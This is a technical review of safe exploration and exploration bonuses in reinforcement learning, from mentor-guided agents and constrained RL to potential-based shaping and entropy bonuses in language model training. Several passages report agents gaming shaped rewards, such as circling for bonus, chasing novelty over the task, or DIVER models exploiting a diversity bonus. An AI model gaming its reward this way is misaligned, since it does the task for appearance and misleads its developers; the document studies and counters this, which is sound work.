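Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It normally takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, but it lets a mentor choose the action when the expected information gain from watching is high.

Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, and that its planning horizon doesn't grow without limit.

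The researchers tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where some cells dispensed rewards and others were traps that, once entered, gave −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. But the mentor's perfect knowledge of the traps made this an easy test, and even in theory Mentee is safe only while exploring. It can still destroy itself while exploiting if it wrongly generalises from what it has seen.

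Letting a person veto dangerous actions would interfere less, and Cohen and colleagues agree that it's better when the person can recognise danger in time. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and they might not recognise the danger if a machine began one.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later examined how much help an agent needs in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They model the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of each decision's chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

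Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that must also earn reward. Their agent asks a mentor for help when it meets a situation unlike any it has experienced, so novelty leads to caution instead of a bonus. They compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that has ruined its prospects can't count as successful. Both the agent's average shortfall and how often it asks for help fall to zero over time, provided that knowledge transfers between similar situations.

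The bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, so the bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, reducing the bound on the average tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension and 10²² times as many with ten. Describing a real robot's or vehicle's situation takes far more than ten dimensions, so the result proves that safe learning is possible in principle but is little help in estimating how long a mentor would have to stay.

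### Limiting the expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning is the more common approach in practice. The designers define a cost c_t for unsafe events, separate from the reward r_t, and set a limit d:

maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

Many methods combine the reward and the cost limit d into a single objective, E[Σ r_t] − λ(E[Σ c_t] − d). The weight λ rises while the agent's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. A large enough novelty bonus could outweigh a fixed penalty, but under a constraint the optimal policy's expected cost must stay within d, whatever bonus is added to the reward.

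The most widely used tests come from Safety Gym and its successor, Safety Gymnasium. In a typical task, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering hazard zones or knocking into vases, and each violation counts as 1 per step. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes other Safety Gymnasium tasks, which count leaving a safe region or exceeding a speed limit as violations. Researchers often set the limit d at around 5 to 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

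Such a limit does not guarantee safety. With d = 25, an agent can meet it by incurring a cost of 100 in a quarter of its episodes and none in the rest. The limit also covers only the events that the designers thought to count, and the agent may violate it many times during training before reaching a final policy that meets it.

An agent often violates constraints during training because it underestimates its future cost, which it has to learn to predict. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) corrects this with an intrinsic cost, which raises the predicted cost in risky areas. The method greatly reduced violations with little or no loss of reward. Adding a constant to every cost estimate was less reliable, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

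Heavy penalties for early violations can also leave an agent stuck with an overly cautious policy, as Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem by steering the agent toward actions that might earn high reward, and giving predicted cost more weight whenever it exceeds the limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) note in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that this method doesn't enforce the limit while the agent collects data. Their version shortens each exploratory change to an action so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. They acknowledge that this doesn't work well early in training, when the cost predictions are still poor.

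If dangerous states stay novel, novelty might also serve as a warning. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tests this idea on a small scale in a simulated driving task. The researchers replaced a danger score from a vision-language model with the error from random network distillation, and every run ended above its cost limit. The error was so small throughout training that it changed the effective limit by less than 0.005. The test provides little evidence about whether danger and novelty are correlated, because the researchers changed three components at once and didn't check whether the novel steps were the costly ones.

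### Curiosity with a safety limit

Two related methods combine a novelty bonus with a cost limit. Both train several models of the environment and use their disagreement, σ, to measure how unfamiliar an action's consequences are. They use σ as a reward for exploring and also add it, multiplied by a weight, to the predicted cost. The agent is therefore rewarded for taking an unfamiliar action, but that action also counts more toward the cost limit until the agent knows more about it.

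*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts with policies known to be safe and explores wherever the models disagree most, as long as a pessimistic estimate of the cost stays within the limit. The agent's only reward in this first stage is σ, which it drops in the second stage to pursue the task reward under the same limit. Exploring first also helps with safety, because as the agent learns about the edge of its safe territory, the pessimistic estimates fall and more policies qualify as safe. However, the agent can only approach the best policy it can reach through a series of safe steps, so it may miss a better one on the far side of a dangerous region.

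The researchers first tested ActSafe on a pendulum with a speed limit, letting agents explore for ten episodes. ActSafe stayed within the limit, while a version without its pessimism and a separate curiosity method with no safety constraint both broke it. ActSafe's caution then made it slightly worse than the other two at swinging the pendulum upright.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use a cautious policy as a fallback. Their method, SOOPER, has no separate exploration stage and trains the agent on the task reward plus a multiple of σ. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then hands over to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has incurred 4, and the models predict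 another 3. With an uncertainty penalty of 2, the total is 9 and the agent goes ahead, but with a penalty of 4, the total is 11 and the cautious policy acts instead.

SOOPER stayed within its safety limits throughout training on five simulated tasks and on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres. On the car, it ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy. Its safety guarantee holds only if the cautious policy is safe and the models' uncertainty estimates are accurate.

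These results show that a safety limit can contain a curious agent. There is much less evidence on how many violations the bonus itself adds, because the clearest safety comparisons keep the bonus and change the safety mechanism. An experiment by As and colleagues did compare ActSafe with an agent that had no bonus, on three Safety Gym tasks with sparse rewards. ActSafe earned far more reward and exceeded the cost limit only once. But violations didn't count during these agents' first 200,000 training steps, out of 5 million.

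Wendl and colleagues varied the size of SOOPER's bonus on a task of swinging up a pole on a cart. The agent did best with a moderate bonus. It explored too little with a small one and sacrificed too much reward with a large one. In theory the bonus shouldn't affect whether SOOPER stays within its limit, because the rule for handing over to the cautious policy applies whatever the agent was trying to do. A larger bonus could still make the agent trigger that handover more often.

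## Adding an exploration bonus without changing the task

A cost limit can keep an exploring agent out of danger, but a novelty bonus can still draw it away from its task. Designers usually want the bonus to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. One form of bonus, known since 1999, guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but the agent can still learn badly on the way to it.

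### How a bonus changes the best policy

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, because it was rewarded for part of each circle and was not punished for the rest.

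A novelty bonus can have the same effect. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%. Reaching the goal is worth 10 and ends the episode. Elsewhere, a screen of random images gives a bonus of 1 per step indefinitely. Watching it forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so the best policy for the combined reward never goes to the goal. A bonus below 0.1 per step would solve the problem here, but designers often don't know in advance how much task reward is available. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which route an agent prefers.

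### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. In their alternative, potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Over N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

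The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy therefore gets the same total bonus from a given start, and policies differ only in the task reward they earn.

In the example, let the screen have a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0.

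| Move | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Reaching the screen | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 |
| Staying for another step | 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 |
| Leaving | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

Staying forever brings a penalty of 0.01 at each later step. The discounted penalties add up to 0.99, which cancels the bonus for arriving. The bonus and penalties also sum to exactly zero if the agent leaves after any number of steps. The goal is still worth 10, so the best policy is to go there.

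The proof shows that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen's slides add that this equal shift occurs under any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

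Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, an agent that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with value estimates taken from the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct it.

### Episodes that end

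When an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero, and it depends on where the agent finished. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, moving from a state with zero potential to the first gives a total reward of 109.9, and moving to the second gives 990, so shaping makes the agent prefer the state with no task reward.

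The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent had built up. This matters for language models because every answer is an episode that ends with its last token. *Length Value Model* (2026) applies this condition to answer length. A direct penalty on length changes what the model is trained to do, whereas a potential that ends at zero only spreads information about length across the tokens.

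### Bonuses that depend on the past

A curiosity bonus doesn't fit this scheme directly, because it depends on the agent's whole learning history as well as its current state. The same room may produce a large prediction error on the first visit and almost none on the hundredth. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier proof that the guarantee still holds when potentials change over time. But that proof applies to bonuses that are differences in potential, and an ordinary curiosity bonus doesn't have that form.

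Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, solve this by making the history part of the state. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) describes an agent that starts with beliefs about which environment it might be in and learns more as it acts. Its state consists of its physical situation plus everything it has observed so far, the history h_t. The bonus becomes

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

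where φ can measure what the agent has learned as well as where it is.

Lidayan and colleagues first apply this to meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. They prove that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged if and only if it has this form. They tested the result on a game with ten pulls and two levers, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. For the potential, they used the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever paid out first. This sped up training, and the agent still learned the best strategy. When they used the same count as a plain bonus instead, the agent learned to stick with the first lever to pay out, even when it was the bad one.

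In ordinary reinforcement learning, φ must also never fall and must have an upper limit. Suppose there are 100 levers and φ counts how many different ones the agent has tried. The count can rise by at most 100 during training, so the bonus eventually has no new levers to reward. Lidayan and colleagues prove that, for any margin ε, there comes a point after which the best policy for the combined reward is within ε of the best policy for the task. The theorem doesn't give a limit on how long this takes.

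In an experiment with 100 levers, only one gave a reward. With a count-based bonus, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time. A bonus for the entropy of the last ten pulls never ran out, and the agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and others.

Prediction error can rise as well as fall, so it doesn't meet the condition. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting curiosity into two parts. An ordinary potential Φ(s) would use the prediction error of a fixed model to mark unfamiliar places. A history potential φ(h) would record the best accuracy the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of observations. An agent in front of a noisy TV would then gain nothing by staying, because its accuracy can't keep rising and the ordinary potential gives no net reward for remaining in one place. Designers could replace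 the fixed model and the set of observations, but only between episodes.

### A preserved optimum can still be hard to learn

The same researchers tried three bonuses on a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The task reward was −1 per step until the car reached the goal or 200 steps had passed.

| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the valley floor | The car learned to avoid the goal and collect more bonus |
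| The same distance as an ordinary potential | The best policy was unchanged, but learning was no better |
| The greatest distance so far as a history potential | The car learned to reach the goal sooner |

The ordinary potential may have failed because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back, even though it has to roll back to build up speed. The guarantee covers the policy that a perfect optimiser would choose, but a learning agent responds to the rewards it receives as it learns, and these can discourage behaviour it needs.

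The gap is much wider in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents need a bonus to find any reward consistently. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed PBIM, which lets the agent collect curiosity bonuses during an episode and deducts them all at the last step. In small grid worlds, this kept agents from settling on poor policies. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent learns in an episode is still valuable after the episode ends.

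In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PBIM and two other methods that preserve the best policy, using random network distillation as the bonus. None did better than the unmodified bonus, and PBIM never scored a point. PBIM cancels earlier bonuses with a deduction at the end of the episode. Because future rewards are discounted, this deduction has to grow as 1/γᴺ over an episode of N steps. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the start requires a final deduction of about 23,000, which overwhelmed the rest of the agent's learning signal.

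A second method, Generalized Reward Matching, deducts each bonus after a fixed delay. It worked best with a one-step delay but still scored significantly below the plain bonus. The third, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, shrinks the bonus steadily to zero by halfway through training. Its agents did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. They finished with lower scores than agents trained with the plain bonus, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

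Forbes and colleagues' method changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions the agent currently estimates are best for the task. The best version phases in this correction as the estimates improve, and it scored significantly higher than the plain bonus over 20 runs of each. The agent still receives bonuses late in training, which may explain the method's advantage over methods that remove them. However, the proof that the best policy is unchanged relies on good value estimates, which an agent that has found almost no reward doesn't have.

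### Adjusting the bonus to protect the task reward

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards* takes a different approach: it keeps the ordinary bonus and changes how much it counts. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, maximise the combined reward under the constraint that the policy earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so their algorithm, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), estimates it with a second policy:

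1. A task policy learns from the task reward only.
2. A mixed policy learns from (1 + α) times the task reward plus the intrinsic reward.
3. The two take turns collecting experience, switching when the objective stops improving.
4. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less. If it earns more, α falls.

Chen and colleagues first used a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where randomly placed dots kept producing novelty. The dots distracted the agent trained with random network distillation, and it did worse than an agent trained without a bonus. With EIPO, α fell while the agent searched for the goal and rose once the agent found it.

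They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, estimating the probability that a run of one method outscores a run of another on the same game. Random network distillation had a 0.49 probability of outscoring training without a bonus, so its gains and losses across games roughly cancelled out. For EIPO with the same bonus, the probability was 0.65 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring a version that reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule can't suit every game, and in Carnival EIPO's score jumped late in training, when α fell and exploration increased.

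EIPO achieved this improvement without performing worse on games that need exploration. On games where random network distillation beats training without a bonus, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than the best competing method's, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell them apart. Gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced the bonus with Pathak and colleagues' prediction-error curiosity.

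As Forbes and colleagues point out, there is no proof that EIPO leaves the best policy unchanged. Its constraint compares the mixed policy with the task policy found so far, which may itself be poor. EIPO does, however, apply a correction during training when the bonus is reducing the agent's task reward.

### A diversity bonus for mathematical reasoning

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies potential-based shaping to language models with a method called DIVER. For each mathematics problem, the model writes eight answers. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, plus a bonus for differing from the other seven. One measure of difference is based on how few word sequences an answer shares with the others. Another is the fraction of its formulas that appear in none of the others.

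Hu and colleagues treat the diversity of a partly written answer as its potential. The bonuses over all T tokens add up to γᵀd(o), where d(o) is the diversity of the finished answer o, because the prompt alone has a diversity of zero. They cite the 1999 theorem to claim that the best policy is unchanged, but the finished answer's potential isn't zero, which is the case Grześ warned about. The sum is a bonus for diverse answers, so it can change which policy is best. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) makes the same argument for a bonus based on reasoning quality, and there too the finished answer's potential isn't zero.

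Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee but remove the bonus's effect. Every answer to a prompt would receive the same total bonus, which would cancel out because DIVER's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores answers only relative to the others in their group. When training gives one score to a whole answer, a bonus can't both satisfy the theorem and favour diverse answers.

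Even while claiming the guarantee, Hu and colleagues expected the model to over-exploit the bonus during training, because on hard problems a different answer is much easier to produce than a correct one. They added three limits:

- The diversity score can't exceed 0.65.
- Its weight starts at 0.1 and falls during training.
- Only correct answers receive the bonus.

With these limits, DIVER scored higher than GRPO without the bonus. Using the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math and both diversity measures, it averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for GRPO, and 58.8% on three broader tests, compared with 55.2%. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 48.9% of the AIME 2025 competition problems, compared with 42.2%, but that difference is two problems out of 30.

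In ablations, Hu and colleagues gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, instead of only to correct ones. Test accuracy fell severely and answers became extremely long, since a longer answer offered more room to be different. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Measuring diversity on only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens also lowered performance.

A change in the best policy can't easily explain this collapse. At a weight of 0.1 and with the cap in place, the bonus is worth at most 0.065, while a correct answer is worth 1, so when the model can solve a problem, solving it still earns far more reward than being different.

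GRPO's scoring rule suggests a better explanation. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of eight is correct and there is no bonus, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, and the correct answer scores 2.65. If all eight are wrong, and the most unusual one earns a diversity bonus of 0.06 while the others earn 0.04, it also scores 2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. So on problems the model can't yet solve, training rewards only diversity, however small the bonus's weight.

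Giving the bonus only to correct answers prevents this, because the answers in an all-wrong group then get equal rewards. The same rescaling still applies when all eight answers are correct, so training favours the most unusual one as strongly as it would favour the only correct answer in a group. A low weight therefore doesn't keep the bonus's effect small on easy problems either.

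## Entropy bonuses in language model training

Developers add an entropy bonus so that a model keeps trying alternatives during reinforcement learning. It is simpler than DIVER's bonus, which required comparing whole answers, because it uses only the probabilities that the model already computes for each token. However, its coefficient is hard to set for language models. A small coefficient may have almost no effect, and one five times larger can turn the output into gibberish.

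### Why training on checked answers lowers entropy

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code with tests. It often uses GRPO, as DIVER did. Each answer's advantage is roughly its reward minus the average reward of its group. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in answers with a negative one.

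Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose entropy dropped from 0.188 to 0.070 nats per token over 250 steps, a decline researchers call entropy collapse. The agent's answers to the same problem became more alike and so earned the same reward. When that happens, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

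Not every update lowers entropy, however. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, give a formula that estimates how training on one token changes the entropy at that position. Take a made-up position where one token has a probability of 80% and two others have 10% each. For small updates of equal size, the formula gives these relative changes in entropy:

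| Update | To the 80% token | To a 10% token |
|---|---|---|
| Raise its probability (correct answer) | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| Lower its probability (wrong answer) | +0.10 | −0.40 |

The model picks the 80% token four times as often as the other two combined. If a token's probability were unrelated to whether the answer was correct, the effects on entropy would cancel on average. In practice, correct answers tend to contain tokens the model already considered likely, so updates that reward likely tokens dominate and entropy falls. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse.

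Entropy can fall because a model uses fewer methods, but it can also fall without any loss of methods, when the model makes fewer mistakes or words each method more uniformly. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) proposes counting the distinct valid methods among a model's correct answers, weighted by how often it uses them. A model that uses four methods equally often has an effective number of 4. If it uses one method 97% of the time and three others 1% each, the number is about 1.2.

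### A bonus on every token

The usual remedy adds the average entropy over the T tokens of an answer to the training objective:

J = J_task + λ · (1/T) Σ H_t

Here H_t is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at position t. Similar bonuses have long been used in robot control. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) contrast that setting with language model training. A simulated walking robot chooses three to six numbers per step for a few hundred to about a thousand steps, while a language model chooses among hundreds of thousands of tokens at each of several thousand steps. Small changes to a motor command also tend to have small effects, whereas most tokens in a vocabulary make no sense at any given point in a text.

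Because the vocabulary is large, a model can gain more entropy from nonsense than from a sensible alternative. If a model is certain of the next token, moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative creates 0.056 nats of entropy. Spreading the same 1% over 100,000 other tokens creates 0.171 nats, about three times as much. Even small amounts of nonsense do serious harm in long answers. With a 1% chance of a random token at each position, a 1,000-token answer contains about ten of them, and only about one answer in 23,000 has none. The model also conditions on each random token as it continues, which can make its next choice more uncertain.

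Length also affects the balance between the bonus and the task reward. Standard GRPO averages both over the tokens of an answer, which is roughly equivalent to adding λ times the answer's total entropy to its reward. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a completely random 1,000-token answer has about 11,900 nats of entropy. At λ = 0.001, this adds a bonus of 11.9, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Nonsense can therefore be the optimum, as in the example of 10 sensible and 100,000 nonsensical outputs, even at a coefficient that works in practice. Such a coefficient presumably works because training stops long before reaching the optimum.

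### An explosion by step 40

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used in the DIVER results, with two entropy bonus coefficients. At 0.001, training was stable, but the bonus barely affected entropy, which still collapsed early. At 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40 of a planned 714.

The original model and the one whose entropy had exploded then attempted the same competition problem. In the original, a few sensible tokens held nearly all the probability for the first word of the answer. In the exploded model, the distribution was almost uniform, and many of the top-ranked tokens were meaningless. The original model wrote a coherent solution and was uncertain at only a few positions, often words such as "To", "Once" and "Then" that begin a step of reasoning. The exploded model was highly uncertain almost everywhere and wrote mostly meaningless strings.

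The objective may not favour this outcome. The experiments used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO whose published formula doesn't average the task reward over tokens. If the code follows that formula, a bonus coefficient of 0.005 can add at most about 0.06 per answer, so a model that solves at least a tenth of its problems would lose more task reward than it gained from the bonus if its entropy exploded. The cause would then be how training proceeds. The bonus contributes to the update at every token of every answer, while the task reward contributes nothing on problems where the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

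### Limiting where and how far entropy can rise

Jiang and colleagues' alternative, SIREN, changes the bonus in three ways:

1. It counts only likely tokens. At each position, SIREN takes the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, rescales them to sum to 1, and computes the entropy within that set. If the set contains five tokens, the entropy can't exceed 1.6 nats, compared with 11.9 for a whole vocabulary of 150,000.
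2. It counts only the positions with the highest entropy in each answer, where the model is most likely to be choosing between lines of reasoning.
3. It replaces the bonus with a penalty of λ(H − H₀)², where H is the average entropy after the first two limits and H₀ is the value of H at the start of training. Entropy above the target now costs the model as much as entropy below it.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks. "Majority vote" is the accuracy of the most common answer among 8 or 32 answers to each problem, and "single answer" is the average accuracy of individual answers.

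| Training | Majority vote | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.9% | 21.3% |
| No bonus | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| Plain bonus, 0.001 | 49.2% | 44.5% |
| SIREN | 54.6% | 46.1% |
| SIREN, counting all tokens | 49.2% | 43.1% |
| SIREN, counting all positions | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| SIREN, without the target | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Target only | 52.3% | 43.6% |

The target matters most. Without it, entropy rose too high even at a coefficient of 0.0001, although the plain bonus was stable at 0.001. One possible reason is that the set of likely tokens grows as the distribution flattens, because it takes more tokens to reach the chosen share of probability, and this raises the maximum entropy. Averaging over fewer positions also strengthens the bonus's effect on each one.

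SIREN's 5.4-point lead over the plain bonus is less solid than it looks. About three fifths of it comes from solving five more problems across two 30-problem competitions. Jiang and colleagues also chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on the test problems, which probably inflates all the scores. But SIREN also beat the plain bonus on two other models, by 2.4 points on a smaller Qwen and 2.9 on Llama 3.1 8B, where no method exceeded 11%.

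Jin and colleagues found independent support for using a target when they tested an adaptive coefficient on the same base model. Their target is the model's entropy before training, and the bonus applies only while entropy is below it. The coefficient rises by a fixed amount at each step below the target and falls by a fixed amount at each step above it. Entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus, so a model can improve at mathematics without a lasting loss of entropy. But more entropy doesn't reliably mean better performance. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 on programming problems to 0.63 on following instructions.

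### One coefficient, two datasets

The right coefficient also depends on the training data. *Magistral* (Rastogi et al., 2025) describes how the company Mistral trained its first reasoning models. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy fell during training on mathematics despite an entropy bonus, but with the same coefficient it exploded during training on a mixture of mathematics and code.

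Magistral lists the entropy bonus among its unsuccessful approaches. The researchers preferred to loosen a limit on how far each update can raise a token's probability. In the same tests, this kept entropy up on mathematics and let it decline on a mixture of mathematics and code, which they considered the better behaviour in each case.

### How clipping controls entropy

The limit that they loosened is called clipping. To save computing time, developers often make several updates with the same batch of answers. For each token, the algorithm tracks the ratio r between its current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. With A for the advantage, the token contributes

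min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A)

where "clip" replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Both ε values are usually 0.2. A token from a good answer then has no incentive to become more than 1.2 times as likely, and a token from a bad answer has no incentive to fall below 0.8 times its old probability.

The upper clipping limit mainly restricts rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% stops gaining at 1.2%, while a token that starts at 90% is unaffected because its limit would be 108%. Raising the probability of rare tokens tends to increase entropy, so raising ε_high to 0.28, which lets the 1% token reach 1.28%, leaves more room for entropy to grow. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, popularised this change under the name Clip-Higher.

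*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduces it. The paper isolates the effect of clipping by analysing random rewards, which contain nothing to learn from. The result depends on a pretrained model placing most of the probability on a few tokens, and doesn't hold for every distribution.

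Experiments with real rewards mostly agree. In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy collapsed with both limits at 0.2, rose when the upper limit was 0.28, and collapsed furthest when the lower limit was 0.28. Tightening the lower limit to 0.12 slowed the collapse. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), a lower limit of 0.1 made entropy rise throughout training, a limit of 0.2 or more drove it almost to zero, and accuracy fell at both extremes.

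### Whether looser clipping is safer than a bonus

*Magistral* recommends Clip-Higher to avoid the instability of an entropy bonus. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, found that Clip-Higher can itself cause an entropy explosion. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with Clip-Higher, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, entropy stayed high and volatile, and accuracy stopped improving.

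The studies disagree partly over the word "explosion". In the SIREN study it meant meaningless text, but Wu and colleagues' model still solved about 40% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt. Its accuracy had also risen quickly during the entropy spike, and accuracy later levelled off in the run without Clip-Higher too, so high entropy can't be the only reason for the plateau. When they compared upper limits, the model scored 32.3% at 0.20, 40.6% at 0.26 and 39.7% at 0.28, so loosening the limit helped, but with no further gain beyond 0.26. This fits *Magistral*, where Rastogi and colleagues had to keep adjusting the limit between 0.26 and 0.28 to hold entropy steady and called careful tuning crucial.

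The larger problem is that no single setting works everywhere. Jin and colleagues and the SIREN study both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an upper limit of 0.28 and no bonus, but they used different training problems and slightly different algorithms. Entropy rose for Jin and colleagues and collapsed in the SIREN study. The number of updates per batch also matters. Jin and colleagues found that more updates made entropy fall faster with the standard limits and rise faster with Clip-Higher. In Verma's search agent, Clip-Higher only postponed the collapse. The effect of Clip-Higher on entropy is about as hard to predict as that of a bonus, though it seems less likely to produce gibberish, since it only loosens a restraint on rare tokens that appeared in good answers and doesn't reward uncertainty itself.

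Wu and colleagues changed the advantage instead. They had found that answers with negative advantages accounted for most of the growth in entropy. This makes sense on hard problems, where most answers are wrong and training keeps lowering the probability of tokens that the model considered likely. Their method replaces the group's average reward with a quantile, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is itself either 0 or 1. At the default setting, the switch comes at a success rate of 60%:

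| Correct answers out of 8 | Method | Correct answer's advantage | Wrong answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Average | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Quantile | +1 | 0 |
| 7 | Average | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 | Quantile | 0 | −1 |

These values are taken before GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. The model learns only from its successes on hard problems and only from its failures on easy ones. About 80% of answers have no influence on training.

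With Clip-Higher still in place, the quantile raised single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 from 39.7% to 48.2%. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts barely changed, from 71.2% to 71.6%. So the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, without solving many new ones.

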